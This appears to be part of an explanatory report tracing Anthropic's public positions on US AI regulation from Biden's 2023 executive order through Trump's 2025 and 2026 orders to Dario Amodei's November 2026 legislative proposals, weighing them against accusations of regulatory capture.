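The accusation is stronger against what Anthropic requested in June 2023. Compulsory outside testing before release would cost far more than a report, and a duty to halt the deployment of a dangerous model is almost impossible to meet once its weights are public. Rules like these could have favoured companies that keep their weights private, as Anthropic does. They would also have applied to Anthropic, which was much smaller than Google or Microsoft and less able to absorb the expense. But Anthropic had wealthy backers, and Platformer noted reports that week that Google was investing up to $2 billion in it. The suspicion persisted in September 2026, when Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government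 scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had faced criticism for backing rules that could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up.

The measures Anthropic chose to praise in November are mostly evidence against the idea that it was trying to shut out competitors. NIST's testing work could help a company that already ran its own evaluations, especially if that company's methods became the standard. But NAIRR was for researchers outside the large companies, so a company trying to shut out competitors would have little reason to promote it. Narayanan and colleagues also welcomed NAIRR, and wanted the government to go further by funding open models that could compete with the leading commercial ones. Clark's testimony to Congress three months later came close to that position.

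## What did Anthropic do after the order was revoked?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This ended the reporting duty in section 4.2, including the Commerce Department's instructions to collect reports from AI developers, and removed the order behind the department's proposed permanent rule. The Defense Production Act remained law, so a later president could require the reports again.

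Three days later Trump signed a replacement. Mintz's *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments* (2025), a law firm's briefing, presents the revocation and the new order as the foundation of a deregulatory approach to AI. Trump's order told agency heads to suspend or eliminate policies made under Biden's order that might conflict with American dominance in AI, according to *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*. Trump also assigned three advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, to write an AI Action Plan.

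Agencies had to sort through Biden's programmes, and some survived. The AI Safety Institute kept testing models, though the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its work with Anthropic was under a voluntary agreement, so it could continue without the order. The NAIRR pilot also continued. Most of what Anthropic had praised in November 2023 outlasted the order, but the reporting requirement, which Anthropic had not mentioned, ended.

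Anthropic appears to have published no statement about the revocation. Dario Amodei commented on it two days later in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says OpenAI’s ‘Stargate’ Venture Seems ‘Chaotic’* (2025), he called the order "a relatively simple thing that didn't do much". He thought it had been "a good thing" but that losing it was "not a big deal".

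Amodei's remark was a fair description of the order's effects up to then, since the reporting requirement had led to only one known survey. But he gave little weight to how valuable reports on the next generation of models might have been.

Amodei also had reasons to be diplomatic. Anthropic was already talking to Trump's team about AI policy, and he hoped the new administration would keep Biden's restrictions on chip exports to China. But he called the $500 billion Stargate data-centre venture, which Trump had announced the day before, "a bit chaotic", so he probably meant what he said about the order. He praised the order in general. Bloomberg explained that it had required companies to share safety test results, but quoted nothing from Amodei about that requirement.

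### The deleted commitments

In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had deleted the July 2023 voluntary commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark had since said the company still intended to honour them. That assurance did not explain why the company had removed the text.

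The timing made the deletion look like an attempt to please the new administration, but no evidence so far establishes the motive. Revoking the order did not cancel the promises, which the companies had made separately, three months before Biden issued it.

Anthropic has kept up many of the practices it promised. On its commitments page dated 23 July 2026, it describes red-teaming by its own staff and by outsiders, testing with CAISI and its British counterpart, published reports on each new model family, and controls on access to its models. Under each topic, Anthropic lists related pledges, such as the G7 code of conduct and the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but it doesn't list the July 2023 promises under any of them. That makes it hard to use these notes to compare Anthropic's current practices with what it told Biden it would do.

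### Advice on the AI Action Plan

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for the Action Plan (Anthropic, 2025). It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the agreements it had made with AI companies. It wanted NIST to develop national security evaluations with the intelligence agencies and the departments of defence and homeland security. It also wanted the government to have classified computing facilities to run these tests and a team of specialists to interpret the results.

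The company supported this with two examples. The first was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released in February and which showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic had found this in its own tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. The second was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. In Anthropic's early tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious, although Anthropic did not think R1 itself was dangerous. Biden's reporting requirement would have been little help with a foreign model like R1, but a government with its own testers could examine it as soon as it was released.

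Anthropic was much more cautious about compulsory testing than it had been in June 2023. It said the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of such risks, and that officials first needed the capacity to gather and weigh that evidence. Its own findings about Claude 3.7 Sonnet were evidence of roughly this kind, but the company seems to have thought they justified more government testing, not yet requiring developers to test by law.

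In its recommendations on testing, security and export controls, Anthropic did not ask Trump to restore the order or the order's reporting requirement. It was willing to defend other Biden-era policies. It cited Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI and wanted the administration to tighten a January 2025 rule on chip exports, under which buyers in many countries could order up to about 1,700 advanced chips without review.

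Much of the rest suited the new president's priorities. Anthropic proposed adding 50 gigawatts of power capacity for AI by 2027, speeding up permits, and having agencies identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, so that AI could help with it.

The White House published the finished plan in July 2025, and Anthropic responded the same day with *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*. The response resembled its November 2023 response in some ways. Anthropic again said it was "encouraged", and it again welcomed government testing of frontier models and the NAIRR pilot. It also urged the administration to keep investing in CAISI and praised the plan's support for research into how models work internally and how to keep them under control.

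This time Anthropic also said it "would have liked to see" more in the plan about getting developers to report publicly on their safety testing and on what their models could do. It objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China.

Section 4.2 of Biden's order had required developers to report to the Commerce Department, which promised to keep their answers confidential. Anthropic proposed public reports instead, which would let outside researchers and journalists compare what a company disclosed with what it did. But a public report has to leave out details that would help an attacker, and those may be the details a government most needs.

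### State laws and the dispute with Sacks

Anthropic wanted Congress to set one national transparency standard. It opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, because the proposal offered no federal rules in return. The Senate voted it down 99 to 1.

With no federal law expected soon, Anthropic supported SB 53, a California bill requiring the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The bill exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei (2025) said in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had proposed this exemption in an early version. Section 4.2 of the order had no such exemption, and Andrew Ng had warned that its threshold would eventually apply to small companies. A revenue test addresses that problem, but it also lets a small company with a dangerous model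 keep its protocol private. Anthropic supported similar laws in New York and, in early 2026, Illinois.

Amodei explained in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company had concentrated on disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was clear that AI might become dangerous but unclear what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Detailed rules written at that point could have created pointless work while missing the real risks. Based on Anthropic's experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, he thought that requirements that mattered little could easily take up 95% of the effort if the list was rigid. In his view, transparency would produce the evidence for better laws later.

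The argument is reasonable, but it overstates how consistent Anthropic's position was. In June 2023 the company asked the government to register large training runs and eventually to make outside testing compulsory, but by 2025 it was asking for considerably less.

David Sacks, by then the White House's leading adviser on AI, objected even to that. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, as Yann LeCun had two years before. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him describing the company's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California".

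Amodei published his statement on 21 October, days after the criticism, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) noted. He did not name Sacks or mention Biden's order. He listed the company's work for the administration, including a two-year defence agreement worth $200 million and an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and said he had publicly praised the Action Plan.

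Amodei replied to the charge that Anthropic wanted to hurt start-ups by saying that tens of thousands of them were its customers. This is only a partial answer, because regulatory capture is about hurting competitors, such as start-ups that train their own models, not customers that build products on Claude. SB 53's revenue exemption is better evidence against the charge because it protects both kinds of start-up. Anthropic was far above the limit, with revenue running at $7 billion a year. SB 53 could still favour Anthropic over another large developer that had no safety protocol ready to publish, but that advantage is much smaller than the one Sacks alleged.

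### Trump's order of June 2026

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had given the administration a reason to take more interest in frontier models. The model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that Anthropic had released it only to a small group of partners. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

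Most of it concerns the defence of government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3, on frontier models, gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a process with three main steps:

1. The government develops a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
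2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that standard.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.

All of this is voluntary for developers. Trump called it a "voluntary framework", and under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged the order even lighter than an earlier draft, which had also proposed only voluntary sharing.

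The design is still closer than Biden's to what Anthropic wanted in 2023. It covers models based on what they can do, with no compute threshold, and government testers can examine the model itself instead of reading the developer's account of its own tests. But the testing covers only cyber capabilities, while Biden's order also covered biological weapons, attempts to influence events and self-replication.

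Anthropic called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI" and said it looked forward to helping carry it out, according to Newswav's *White House offers to vet AI models before release*. OpenAI and Google also called it an important step. Anthropic's welcome in 2023 had been more specific than its rivals', but its statement reported in 2026 was much like theirs.

On 10 June, eight days after the signing, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He was "grateful" for the order, which he thought moved "incrementally" towards a greater role for government, but he wanted much more. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for every model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The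 government could block the release of any model that posed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protections against political favouritism, since officials could use this power to punish companies they dislike.

Anthropic had made no comparable public criticism of Biden's order after its 2023 statement. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected the new proposals to bring fresh accusations that the company wanted strict rules to protect its dominance.

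Within days, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before letting any foreign national use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reported. Trump said the company had "behaved very responsibly" in response. The requirement restricted particular models more tightly than anything in section 4.2 of Biden's order, even though the administration had just ruled out compulsory licensing under its own testing scheme.

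### Amodei's proposal of November 2026

Over the following months, Amodei's focus shifted from testing models before release to controlling how fast companies develop them. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. One of his two reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer.

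In October Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal bill. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A numerical limit makes it harder for officials to act arbitrarily, but someone has to estimate the harm from a model that few people have used, which is difficult to do precisely.

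On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents and share sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators.
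- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block commercial releases, internal use and training itself, through a defined administrative process.
- Outside evaluators working inside each company would get roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors.
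- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei argued that voluntary measures could not be enough, because a single company that ignored them could put the public at risk. Anthropic had adopted some anyway, letting outside evaluators into the company, postponing its next model's training from November to January, and introducing a 14-day wait before using a new model for research on improving later ones.

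Compared with the two presidential orders, the proposal is far more demanding:

| | Biden's order, section 4.2 (2023) | Trump's order, section 3 (June 2026) | Amodei's proposal (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory for developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Earliest stage covered | Planned training | Model under development | Start of training |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model | Risk information, incident reports and test results |
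| Who tests | The developer | The government | Agencies or licensed outsiders |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Can block training, internal use and release |

The first principle is the closest to Biden's reporting requirement, since both give outsiders information while a model is still in training. But Amodei's proposal would require a company to assess the risks, while section 4.2 at first required it only to report the results of any tests it had chosen to run.

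A power to block training goes beyond even Anthropic's requests of June 2023, which would have halted only the deployment of dangerous models. It also makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic was acting in its own interest. A waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up, but a limit on the whole industry's pace could instead help the leader stay ahead. Which effect was stronger would depend on details that Amodei, who called his plan an "early outline", had not yet given.

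Most of this would need an act of Congress. Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January 2027 and had promised to work on AI regulation. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed, and that Democrats would need enough votes to override the veto.
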